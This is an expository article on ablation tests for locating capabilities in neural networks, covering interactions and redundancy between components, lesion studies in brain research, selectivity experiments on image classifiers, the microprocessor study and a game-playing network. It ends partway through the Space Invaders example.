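# Single-Component Ablation Tests for Locating Capabilities in Neural Networks

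## What an ablation test measures and what it can miss

An ablation test disables one part of a trained neural network and measures what the network can no longer do. Researchers use such tests to find out which parts matter for a given capability, such as recognising a handwritten digit or completing a sentence with the right name. A collapse in performance is fairly easy to interpret, but a lack of change is much harder, because a network can carry the same capability in several places at once, and removing one of them may not affect performance.

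A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, called weights, get their values from training on examples. Its smallest working part is the neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Neurons form layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before it. Networks for images use filters, small grids of weights that slide across the picture and respond wherever a particular pattern occurs. Most language models are transformers, in which attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. Each head adds its output to the residual stream, a running total (one list of numbers per word) that all later layers read. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) points out that the stream passes straight through each layer, so information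 always has a route around any single head. A component is any part that an experimenter can disable by itself, from a neuron or filter to a head or whole layer.

### Running the test

In an ablation test, the experimenter chooses a behaviour and a metric, measures the intact network, disables a component, measures again, and compares the drop with a control. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) describe a small experiment in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*. The behaviour was classifying handwritten digits, and the metric was accuracy on 10,000 test images. The intact network scored 94.64%. They disabled each of the 20 neurons in the first hidden layer in turn by setting its incoming weights to zero, then ran the test images again. Accuracy fell by 44.5 percentage points without neuron 12, but by only 1.4 without neuron 6.

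The control guards against the trivial explanation that any damage of that size would have hurt performance. A common choice is to disable another component of the same kind; another is to score the same ablation on a task that the component should not affect. In the digit network, the other 19 neurons serve as the control. Disabling any one of four of them barely affects performance, so the drop from disabling neuron 12 clearly reflects something about that neuron.

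Accuracy is a suitable measure for a classifier, but researchers often prefer the logit difference for language models. A logit is the raw score a model assigns to a possible next word before it converts scores to probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer.

Most work on language models disables a component by overwriting its output while the network runs, leaving the weights unchanged. The experimenter has to choose the replacement. Zero ablation uses 0, and mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset. Resampled ablation uses the component's output on another input, picked at random. Counterfactual ablation uses its output on an input that differs in one chosen respect, usually one that changes the right answer. These names are not used consistently. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim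 and Nanda, 2024) applies the name "resample ablation" to the counterfactual kind.

These choices remove different information. Heimersheim and Nanda take the prompt "The Colosseum is in". While a model processes it, the activations encode that the text is English, that it states a fact about a place, and which landmark it concerns. Zeroing a component destroys all of this information that it carried, while swapping in its output from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, writes that researchers generally regard zero as unprincipled unless 0 is the component's resting value, and that the mean can be a state the network never enters. For example, if the joint outputs of two neurons always lie on a circle, their mean is the circle's centre. Experiments that compare replacement values show that the choice can change the test's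 conclusion about a component.

### A method from brain research

The logic of ablation tests is about two centuries old. Tizard's *Theories of Brain Localization from Flourens to Lashley* begins its experimental history with Pierre Flourens, who cut away the hemispheres of pigeons layer by layer and saw that sight and hearing faded together. In 1824 he concluded that the hemispheres were a single organ. Tizard thinks the animals must have suffered far wider damage than Flourens intended. In 1861 Paul Broca drew the opposite conclusion from the autopsy of a patient who had lost the ability to speak and little else. He found a lesion at the base of the left third frontal convolution and announced that this region was the centre for speech.

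Ablation experiments were late to adopt proper controls. In 1907 Shepherd Franz removed the frontal lobes of ten monkeys and cats that had learned to escape from a puzzle box. For comparison, he operated on other animals, cutting only the membrane around the brain or removing either one frontal lobe or other lobes. Karl Lashley then ran fifty rats through mazes before and after removing pieces of cortex. He reported in 1929 that the loss depended on how much cortex he had removed and hardly at all on where he had removed it, and concluded that the cortex works as a unit in maze learning.

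Walter Hunter and Ivan Pavlov interpreted the same data differently. A rat can find its way by several senses, so if a lesion removes one, the animal can use the others. Each lesion therefore weakens the habit a little, but no single lesion abolishes it. On this reading, the functions have definite locations, and several of them support the same habit. Tizard found the later evidence conflicting. The dispute matters for neural networks because both sides accepted the lesion results and still disagreed about what they meant. Removing one region at a time could not determine whether a function was spread through the whole brain or whether several localized functions could substitute for one another.

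Human patients add a further difficulty. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* compared four lesion inference methods on simulated strokes, where the investigators had chosen in advance which areas supported the function. Methods that consider one region at a time placed the function partly in the wrong areas, especially where lesions overlapped and occurred together. Methods that consider all regions at once did better.

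An experimenter with an artificial network doesn't have to contend with infections or ragged lesions. Allen Newell borrowed the word "ablation" for artificial intelligence in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, explain that silencing one neuron is technically hard in a living brain but easy and exact in an artificial network, where the experimenter can also record how every other neuron responds. Inferring what a component does from the effects of removing it, however, has the same limits as it did for Hunter and Pavlov.

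### Presence, necessity and location

People who report ablation results often conflate three claims: that the network has the capability, that a certain component is necessary for it, and that the capability is located in that component.

A large drop in performance after ablating a component supports the claim that the network, as it stands, needs that component. It does not show that the component performs the task, because the component might only supply something that the real mechanism needs in order to run. Neurologists drew this distinction early. In *On the Nature of the Duality of the Brain* (1874), Hughlings Jackson accepted that damage to the left half of the brain could make a patient speechless, but insisted that "to locate the damage which destroys speech" is not to locate speech. The British psychologist Richard Gregory made a similar point about radios in an interview for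 Web of Stories. Removing a part may make a radio howl, but nobody would conclude that the part was a howl suppressor. The radio is now a different machine, in which every other part works under changed conditions. Similarly, *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* notes that a lesion usually disturbs connected regions that are themselves intact.

Even when an ablation test shows that a component is necessary, the result applies only to the network as currently trained, because further training can restore the lost ability. Meyes and colleagues also removed a quarter of the filters from either of the two most sensitive layers of VGG-19, a large image classifier. One more pass through the training images brought accuracy back to within a percentage point of the original. Franz's animals likewise lost the ability to solve the puzzle box and then relearned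 it.

A null result does not justify denying any of the three claims. Suppose an experimenter disables a layer's heads one at a time, sees no drop in performance, and concludes that the layer takes no part in the task. The network still performs the task, so the capability is present, and two heads in that layer may each do the whole job, so that disabling one leaves the other working. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, makes the corresponding mistake about location. It describes running a model on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation copied from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", and states that if the output does not change, "the relevant information was encoded elsewhere". The information may have been encoded both there and elsewhere, with the unchanged copy still leading the model to answer "Rome".

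A null result comes closest to refuting the claim that a component is necessary. It shows that the network can do without the component on the inputs tested, by the metric chosen, with the replacement value used and everything else in working order. The last of these conditions causes most of the problems in practice. The result also depends heavily on the metric, as Hughlings Jackson's patients show. He inferred that the right half of the brain also holds processes for words, because patients whose left-sided damage had made them speechless still understood the sentence "gold is yellow". Measuring only speech would have missed these processes, since extensive damage to the right half left speech intact.

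### Effects and interactions

A little notation makes it possible to state exactly what removing components one at a time leaves out. Let $M(S)$ be the value of the metric when the experimenter has disabled every component in the set $S$, and $M(\varnothing)$ its value for the intact network. The ablation effect of $S$ is

$$E(S) = M(\varnothing) - M(S),$$

so a positive effect means damage. For two components $A$ and $B$, the interaction is what the joint effect adds to the two single effects:

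$$I(A,B) = E(AB) - E(A) - E(B).$$

A positive interaction means that losing both costs more than the single tests would predict, and a negative one that it costs less. It is also the amount by which the effect of $B$ grows once $A$ has gone. For a larger set $T$ the definition becomes an alternating sum over all its subsets $R$:

$$I(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, E(R).$$

With three components this gives $E(ABC) - E(AB) - E(AC) - E(BC) + E(A) + E(B) + E(C)$. The formula subtracts everything attributable to smaller groups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues use this convention and show that the joint effect of any set is exactly the sum of its members' single effects and the interactions among all its pairs, triples and larger groups. Single ablation measures only the single effects.

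Three toy networks show how much the result of an ablation test can depend on the rest of the network. Each has two components, $A$ and $B$, whose outputs $a$ and $b$ both equal 1. Disabling a component sets its output to 0. The OR network returns the larger of $a$ and $b$, the AND network returns the smaller, and the additive network returns their sum.

| Network | Intact output | E(A) | E(B) | E(AB) | I(A,B) |
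|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR (maximum) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AND (minimum) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The phrase "depends on several components jointly" fairly describes the output of all three networks, though the three cases have little in common. In the AND network, which needs both components, single ablation detects both. It also detects both in the additive network, where the two individual losses add up to the joint loss. In the OR network it detects neither, although removing the two together destroys the output.

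Mueller illustrates the OR case with a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it. The bottle would still have broken if either one had not thrown, so a test that removes one throw at a time would find that neither caused the break. The equivalent in a network might be a neuron that promotes the names of countries and receives input from two others, one responding to geographical terms and one to political terms. If either input alone drives the neuron close to its maximum, removing one of them barely changes its output.

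Ablating pairs of components can also miss ones that matter. In an OR network with three components, removing any one or two has no effect, so every pair interaction is also 0. Only removing all three shows that any of them matters.

Single-component tests cannot distinguish between whole families of explanations. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, describe this problem in terms of the states that an experiment reaches. Testing one component at a time varies $a$ while $b$ keeps its normal value, or the reverse. Any term that is zero in all those states can be added to an explanation without changing its predictions about the data. If neither component feeds the other, and both normally output 1, then $(1-a)(1-b)$ is such a term. When outputs are 0 or 1, the toy OR network equals $1 - (1-a)(1-b)$, so single ablation cannot distinguish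 it from a network that always returns 1. The toy AND network equals $a + b - 1 + (1-a)(1-b)$, so single ablation cannot distinguish it from $a + b - 1$.

Kadu and colleagues also calculate how the gap grows with the number of components. Suppose that components influence each other only linearly and that every candidate explanation is a polynomial of degree three or less. With two components, such a polynomial has 10 free coefficients, and single tests fix 7 of the 10 dimensions, leaving 30.0% open. With five components, they fix 16 of 56 and leave 71.4% open. The results were less clear-cut in 185 runs on real models, namely GPT-2 small (a language model that OpenAI released in 2019) and two Qwen models. Single tests never left a third-degree explanation wholly unconstrained, but they constrained some poorly. In 171 runs, the interaction that the researchers predicted from the link between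 two components was more than ten times larger, in mean square, when they changed both at once. An interaction that single tests cannot exclude may still be small. For one pair of heads in GPT-2 small, changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size.

Gong and colleagues prove a related result about backup components, which do nothing until another component fails. They construct a network in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect. No score computed from those quantities in the intact network can distinguish the two. Disabling the primary component first reveals the difference.

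Mueller cautioned in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated strict, simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, and that the effects of separate causes in networks often add up. When they do, removing any one component makes a difference, so single ablation can find them all if the metric is sensitive enough.

### Many small contributions and a threshold

An ablation test that measures only accuracy can miss heads that contribute to the right answer. Suppose ten heads each raise the right answer's logit lead over the wrong answer by 0.3, while the rest of the model favours the wrong answer by 1. The lead is 2, so the model answers correctly. Removing any one head lowers the lead to 1.7, which doesn't change the answer. Each head's individual effect on accuracy is therefore 0, and the experimenter might dismiss all ten. But removing seven together lowers the lead to −0.1 and makes the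 answer wrong. If the experimenter measured the logit difference instead, removing any one head would reveal its effect of 0.3, and these effects would add up with no interaction between heads.

Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise against using accuracy and other all-or-nothing metrics when searching for components. They also note the opposite error. Once six of the ten heads have been removed, the seventh appears solely responsible for the answer because its removal happens to be the one that changes it. Probabilities are smoother than accuracy but still distort, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

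A threshold effect can also look like redundancy. When Meyes and colleagues disabled pairs of neurons in their digit network, some pairs reduced accuracy by more than the two single removals combined. With one pair, more than half of the images of a certain digit were misclassified only when both neurons were disabled. They took this as evidence that the two neurons represented the same features. That may be right, but two neurons with different features, each adding a little to the correct class's score, would produce the same pattern in accuracy. A positive interaction in accuracy shows that the single-neuron tests missed something, but a continuous metric is needed to tell whether it was a duplicated feature or a small separate contribution.

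### Masking

One component can also hide the harm another does. In a toy network whose output is $a - (1-a)b$, again with both values at 1, $B$ has no influence while $A$ works, so disabling $B$ alone leaves the output at 1. Disabling $A$ alone lowers the output to −1, because $B$ now pushes it the wrong way, and disabling both gives 0. So $E(A) = 2$, $E(B) = 0$ and $E(AB) = 1$, and the interaction is −1. The AND network has the same interaction even though both of its components are useful, whereas $B$ does harm here. The sign of an interaction therefore narrows down the possible arrangements but doesn't identify which one is present.

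Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured something close to this in GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the model should answer "Mary". Earlier work had attributed the behaviour to 26 of the model's heads. Disabling the other 118 heads while leaving those 26 intact lowered the logit difference by 1.44, but disabling the 118 when the 26 were also disabled raised it by 1.08. The interaction between the two groups is therefore −2.52. Disabling every head lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the drop of about 4.8 from disabling only the 26. Testing the 118 only in the intact model would have suggested that they were mildly useful and missed that they lower the logit difference when the 26 are disabled.

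### The cost of testing every combination

The obvious remedy is to test combinations of components, but there are soon too many to test. GPT-2 small, which is tiny by present standards, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, so testing every head individually takes 144 tests. Testing all 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples would be tedious but possible. Testing all $2^{144}$ subsets, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$, would take roughly $7 \times 10^{29}$ years at a million tests a second. With finer components, even testing pairs takes a lot of compute. The same model has 36,864 neurons outside its attention heads, which form about 679 million pairs. Each test also requires running the model on a whole set of prompts.

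Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise. At each step, the experimenter adds to a set the component whose removal does the most further damage. But the first step relies on the effects of removing single components, and in the OR network both effects are zero.

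## Image classifiers: units that matter for one class

Between 2018 and 2020, several research groups removed units (neurons or whole filters) from image classifiers. Some units respond strongly to one kind of picture and hardly at all to others, and researchers had often used such units to explain how a network recognises things. The groups got broadly compatible results but disagreed about whether those results showed that the network needs these units.

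### Selectivity and importance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, concluded that a unit's selectivity tells us little about its importance. They measured class selectivity with an index adapted from neuroscience. For each unit they averaged its activity over the test images of each class, then computed

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

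where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all the other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. A unit averaging 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else would score 0.8. The index gives a low score to a unit that carries a little information about every class, so they repeated the analysis with mutual information, which captures that case, and got similar results.

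Morcos and colleagues then disabled units one at a time by holding their output at zero, and compared the damage with the selectivity scores. They measured damage as the rise in test loss, which reflects how wrong the network's predicted probabilities are on new images. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to zero. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective filters tended to matter less. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, removing selective filters did no more harm than removing others. They suggested that highly selective units might even hurt performance, and that explaining networks through such units "may be misleading". They cautioned that they had measured selectivity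 for classes, not features, so the result might not extend to units that detect a feature.

In the same paper, Morcos and colleagues also removed units cumulatively, in random order, and plotted accuracy against the share removed. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which can only memorise their training images, lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data without shuffled labels, the five that generalised worst also lost accuracy sooner than the five that generalised best. They suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to hit a unit in use.

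Dropout experiments by Morcos and colleagues affect how a null result should be interpreted. Dropout silences a random share of the units at each training step, which might make a network less dependent on any one of them. Morcos and colleagues pointed out that a memorising network could withstand dropout by holding the same information in several units, and that training would favour only as many copies as the dropout rate required. Consistent with this, networks trained on shuffled labels lost little training accuracy until the share of removed units passed the share silenced in training, then deteriorated much faster than networks trained on true labels. If copying is the reason, ablating single units would have almost no effect on such a network, even though it depends heavily on the information the copies hold.

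### The bed unit

A few months later, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that measuring overall accuracy had hidden the damage to individual classes. They trained AlexNet, a classifier with five convolutional layers, to recognise 365 types of scene. One unit in the fifth layer responds to beds. Disabling it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. Disabling a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

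The two sets of numbers fit together because every class had the same number of test images, which makes the overall drop the plain average of the class drops:

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{365}\sum_{c=1}^{365} \Delta_c .$$

With 200 images per class, the youth hostel loss is 46 images out of 73,000, or 0.06 points of overall accuracy. Even losing all 200 images in a class would lower overall accuracy by only 0.27 points. Removing a unit also tends to improve a few unrelated classes slightly, and these gains offset losses in the average. The bed unit was not exceptional. No single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point, but more than half of the removals in the fifth layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

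Even random damage to a network will hurt some class most, so a large loss in the worst-hit of 365 classes could be noise. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared removing single units with removing random mixtures of units. To remove a mixture, they applied a random rotation to the layer's activity, set one coordinate to zero and rotated the result back. Removing single units concentrated the damage on particular classes more than removing random mixtures did, in both AlexNet and the newer ResNet18, so the class-level losses are hard to dismiss as noise.

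The effect of selectivity also depends on the metric. Zhou and colleagues found, as Morcos and colleagues had, that removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but they also found that it reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. They then trained a simple classifier on unit properties from three copies of AlexNet to predict which class each unit mattered to most. On units from two other copies, it was right 38 to 39% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. A unit's responses are therefore a useful guide to what its removal will damage, though the classifier was still wrong for most units.

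Zhou and colleagues ran a greedy search of the kind Mueller suggests, separately for each class, to see how far recognizing a class depends on several units. Removing five units lowered performance on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random sets of units made a negligible difference. The random sets rule out the number of removals as the explanation. They are a weaker check on the search, because it picked every unit for its effect on the same quantity that was reported. Running the same search over random mixtures of units would have been a fairer comparison. The totals also don't show whether the units compensate for one another, because five separate losses of five or six points would also add up to 28.

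The effect of removing a single unit depends partly on how the network was trained. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the fifth layer, the largest drops in accuracy for a single class became much smaller in that layer and larger in the fourth. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity during training, also reduced the largest drops. Two networks with nearly the same accuracy can therefore give quite different results under the same test.

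### Ten classes and twenty neurons

Averaging over classes explains the ImageNet result well, but it cannot fully explain the other two. With only ten classes, losing one of them completely costs about ten points, which nobody would overlook. The digit classifier that Meyes and colleagues took apart in 2019, with hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons, shows what to expect in that setting. The damage from removing a single first-layer neuron differed greatly from digit to digit:

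| Neuron removed | Overall drop (points) | Digits affected |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 lose more than 80 points each; 6 and 8 lose about 30 |
| 3 | 25.4 | 5 improves by 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 | mainly parts of 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 | almost entirely 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | little effect on any digit |

Neuron 19 is the easiest to interpret, since it serves essentially one digit, yet removing it does about a quarter of the damage that removing neuron 12 does. Meyes and colleagues took this as agreement with Morcos and colleagues, but the difference is partly arithmetic. Removing a neuron that serves one digit out of ten can hardly lower overall accuracy by more than about ten points, whereas removing one that serves several digits can lower it far more. Selective units therefore tend to rank low on any overall metric, even when they are essential for their own class.

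Morcos and colleagues, however, removed highly selective units from their digit network with minimal effect. Their network had 128 neurons in each hidden layer, so it had far more room for several neurons to serve the same digit. Meyes and colleagues found that removing neuron 3 improved the recognition of fives. They suggest that training had led the network to misclassify a few fives in order to get many other digits right, and that removing the neuron partly reversed this.

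Removing neurons in pairs produced direct evidence of overlap, even in a layer of only 20 neurons. The network misread more than half the images of the digit 6 when neurons 12 and 19 were both removed, but not when either was removed alone. Neuron 19 seems to matter mainly for 1, so removing it alone would not have revealed its role in recognizing sixes. Neurons 4 and 16 were the pair whose joint removal did the most damage beyond the sum of their separate effects. Neurons 5 and 10 were jointly responsible for certain ones and threes that look alike. Removing them also improved accuracy on fives, by 3.14 points without neuron 5, 0.45 without neuron 10 and 5.16 without both, which is 1.57 more than the sum of the separate gains.

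Removing the neurons one at a time understated how much the classifier relied on them, whether the excess damage comes from redundancy or only from a threshold in the accuracy metric.

### Why the layer matters

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, avoided single ablation because they suspected that neurons were redundant. They ranked neurons by how much each one's output reveals about the class, removed them cumulatively from the top or the bottom of the ranking, and compared the damage with that caused by removing neurons in random order. They averaged each result over 35 to 50 separately trained networks, all fully connected.

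In a digit network, removing the least informative neurons first, as ranked across all layers, did more harm than removing neurons at random. Neurons in the first layer detect general features that reveal little about the class by themselves, and the second layer combines these into class-specific features. With dropout, most first-layer neurons were less informative than any second-layer neuron, so this ranking removed most of the first layer, on which the rest of the network depends, before any of the second. The result therefore gives less support to Morcos and colleagues than it appears to.

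When Amjad and colleagues ranked and removed neurons within one layer at a time, the relationship generally became positive, meaning that removing informative or selective neurons did the most damage. They describe the conflict as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. This resolves only part of the dispute, because Morcos and colleagues had also calculated the correlation separately for each layer of their CIFAR-10 network and found that the early layers produced most of the negative relationship. Batch normalisation may account for some of the difference, since Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained with it.

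Removing neurons layer by layer also shows how redundant a layer can be. The fourth hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network had 500 neurons, and the network could still classify until about 250 of the highest-ranked were removed. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy, so an experimenter would learn almost nothing by removing a single neuron from such a layer.

Amjad and colleagues acknowledge that scoring neurons individually can also misjudge their importance. Two neurons with identical outputs would both score high, although the network would need only one of them if the next layer's weights were adjusted. Conversely, suppose two neurons each take the value 0 or 1, and the image belongs to one class when the values match and to the other when they differ. Each neuron alone reveals nothing about the class and scores 0, but together they determine it completely. Ablating one neuron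 at a time would detect the second pair, since losing either neuron ruins the answer, but might well miss the first.

### Training networks to do without selectivity

In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticize ablation, the method both sides of the argument had used. Morcos had himself led the paper that started the argument. They object first that redundancy can make an important property look unimportant when neurons are removed one at a time. Their second objection would hold even without redundancy. Ablation removes a neuron from a network that was trained with it, so it cannot show whether the network had to learn selective neurons in the first place, or whether having them is an advantage.

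Their alternative was to control selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c} y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}.$$

The first term is the usual penalty for assigning a low probability $\hat{y}_c$ to the correct class, for which $y_c$ is 1. In the second term, $\mu_{SI}$ is the selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. The loss penalizes selectivity when $\alpha$ is negative and rewards it when $\alpha$ is positive.

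Discouraging selectivity did little harm. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering the mean selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At 0.12, accuracy was about the same as at 0.35. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, a 20-fold reduction in selectivity lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested, and the strongest setting reduced the ResNet18's accuracy to about 25%.

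The networks could have lowered the selectivity penalty by spreading the same selectivity over combinations of units, where the index would not detect it. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by searching for the weighted combinations of units with the highest class selectivity. The selectivity they found this way was also lower under stronger penalties, so training had suppressed selectivity rather than just moving it.

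These experiments avoid the problem of redundancy because they change all the units at once. They show that a convolutional network can learn to classify images with very little class selectivity, but not whether an AlexNet trained in the ordinary way needs its bed unit. The bed unit detects an object that appears in several kinds of scene. This is feature selectivity, which Morcos and colleagues had set aside in 2018, and not clearly class selectivity, so a network could score low on the class-selectivity index and still contain bed detectors.

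A second paper from 2020, Leavitt and Morcos's *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, proposes a test that would compare the two possibilities directly. If the network relies on single neurons to represent curves, removing a neuron that detects curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, and removing a more selective one should reduce it more. If the network relies on many neurons together, removing the weighted combination that best represents curves should reduce accuracy more than removing any one neuron. Zhou and colleagues' rotation test is similar, but it compared units with random combinations, which nobody expected to represent anything in particular.

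Later work offers a reason why networks have selective units that they can manage without. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity in the early and intermediate layers rises sharply during the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and soon subsides. Single ablation showed that these units matter much more in that period than later, so the result of removing one depends on when in training it is removed. On this account, the selective units in those layers of a trained network are largely left over from a stage when they helped it learn.

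### From single units to groups

Much of the work on vision models in 2025 and 2026 looks for groups of units to remove together. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) estimate how much each channel (the output of one filter) adds to the network's top score for each of 50,000 images. They then train a small second network to rebuild the resulting patterns from a limited set of recurring groups. In ResNet-50, these groups matched image classes more closely than single channels did, although the procedure never used the class labels. Removing 2% of the channels, picked from the two groups most closely tied to the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels left a network that could recognise black widows and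 little else. The method worked less well on a vision transformer, which applies the transformer design to patches of an image. Since the estimates come from the intact network, they could overlook a channel that matters only once others have failed.

*Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports four comparisons in which removing neurons chosen jointly across layers lowered accuracy by 2.40 to 26.50 points, while removing those with the highest activation changed it by no more than 2.80 points in either direction. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) compares against random removal instead. Removing a chosen set of connected units lowered a vision transformer's accuracy by 33.85 points, and removing the same number at random lowered it by 0.81. A large gap over random removal shows that the search found something important, but it is a less demanding test than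 the comparison with high-activation neurons because almost any sensible method should beat chance.

Researchers can also draw unsupported conclusions about location from group removals. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) studies a model whose units lie on a sheet, with similar ones close together, as in the visual cortex. Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in its vision encoder selectively impaired face recognition. The paper concludes that recognising faces depends on this cluster and not on selective units elsewhere on the sheet. The experiment shows that face recognition depends on the cluster, but it doesn't rule out that units elsewhere are needed too, because suppressing the cluster doesn't test them.

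Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, removed individual weights (single connections) rather than whole neurons, and tested whether the largest weights were also the most important for accuracy. The top 10% by size overlapped with the top 10% by importance by at most about 25%. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10%, so size somewhat predicts importance, but much less than the common practice of deleting small weights assumes. The importance ranking comes from removing one weight at a time, however, so a weight ranks low if another can do its job. Chen and colleagues also removed the largest 10% of weights and then retrained the network. Accuracy stayed 10 to 20% below the baseline, and they traced the loss that retraining could not reverse to a narrow band of weights around the top 0.1%.

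Zhou and colleagues showed that a unit's importance varies from class to class. In the preprint *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, independent researcher Shu (2026) found that the direction of a group's influence can also vary. Shu altered the background texture of images and weakened the response of a fixed group of 384 units in a vision transformer by 10%. The altered background then had more influence on the network's choice between one pair of classes and less on its choice between another pair. A second group showed the reverse pattern. The shifts were tiny, at most 0.0004 of a logit, but they came from the same units in the same run, so neither group can be labeled simply "helpful" or "harmful".

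Shu also tested what makes a single channel worth restoring after pruning, the removal of parts to make a network smaller. The prediction combined how much of the channel's signal the remaining channels cannot reproduce with how strongly the next layer uses it. Across ten places in three networks, the predicted order of channels closely matched the measured one, with rank correlations between 0.865 and 1. A channel can therefore carry a lot of information about a class but be worth little to the network if other channels carry the same information.

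## A game-playing network: removing many combinations of parts

Nobody knows in advance what each unit in an image classifier does, so a wrong conclusion from an ablation test can easily go unnoticed. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the test on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely and that was used in the Apple I and an early Atari games console. They wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would recover what electrical engineering students learn about such a chip.

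"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" tested three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, on a simulation of every transistor in the chip. Each test disabled one transistor by forcing it permanently on, and a game counted as lost if the chip failed to draw the first frame. Of the roughly 3,500 removals, 1,565 had no effect on any game, 1,560 stopped all three, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one.

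By the usual reasoning, some of those 186 are "Donkey Kong transistors", a conclusion Jonas and Kording called "grossly misleading". A transistor belongs to a small circuit, such as an adder, that any program may use. If only Donkey Kong fails without it, Donkey Kong happens to use that circuit while starting up and the other two games don't. A fourth game might need it too. The test correctly identified a part the game needs, but the game isn't located in that part. Hughlings Jackson gave the same warning about speech.

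Jonas and Kording thought a narrower behaviour would have given more meaningful results. If the chip had repeated one arithmetic operation at every step, the damaging removals would have revealed more about the circuits that do arithmetic. A whole game uses too many functions at once. Some of the 1,565 transistors whose removal had no effect may still matter to the game, because a transistor stuck on still does its job whenever its circuit needs it on, and a chip can draw the first frame without using everything the rest of the game requires.

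### The self-loop of neuron 0

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) starts from this result and studies a trained network small enough to damage in tens of thousands of ways. The network plays Space Invaders, in which the player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen, shoots at descending aliens and dodges their fire. An evolutionary algorithm produced the wiring by adding and removing neurons and connections over many generations, keeping the variants that scored best. The final network has 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve neurons receive a compressed description of two successive frames, and six represent the possible actions.

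The network played badly by human standards, with a mean score of 337, compared with 1,652 for a typical person and 148 for random play. It had still learned something, because its score fell to 175 when Fakhar and Hilgetag fed it noise instead of the game, and to 129 when they shuffled its weights.

They first silenced one neuron at a time and averaged the score over 512 trials of 16 games each. Silencing either of two input neurons, −1 and −9, lowered the score severely. Silencing most of the others had little effect, and silencing neurons 4 and −5 improved the score. Silencing neuron 0, which meant cutting all 11 of its connections, hardly changed the score. They then cut the connections one at a time. The most damaging cut was to neuron 0's connection to itself, which ruined the network's play even though cutting all 11 of the neuron's connections together had almost no effect.

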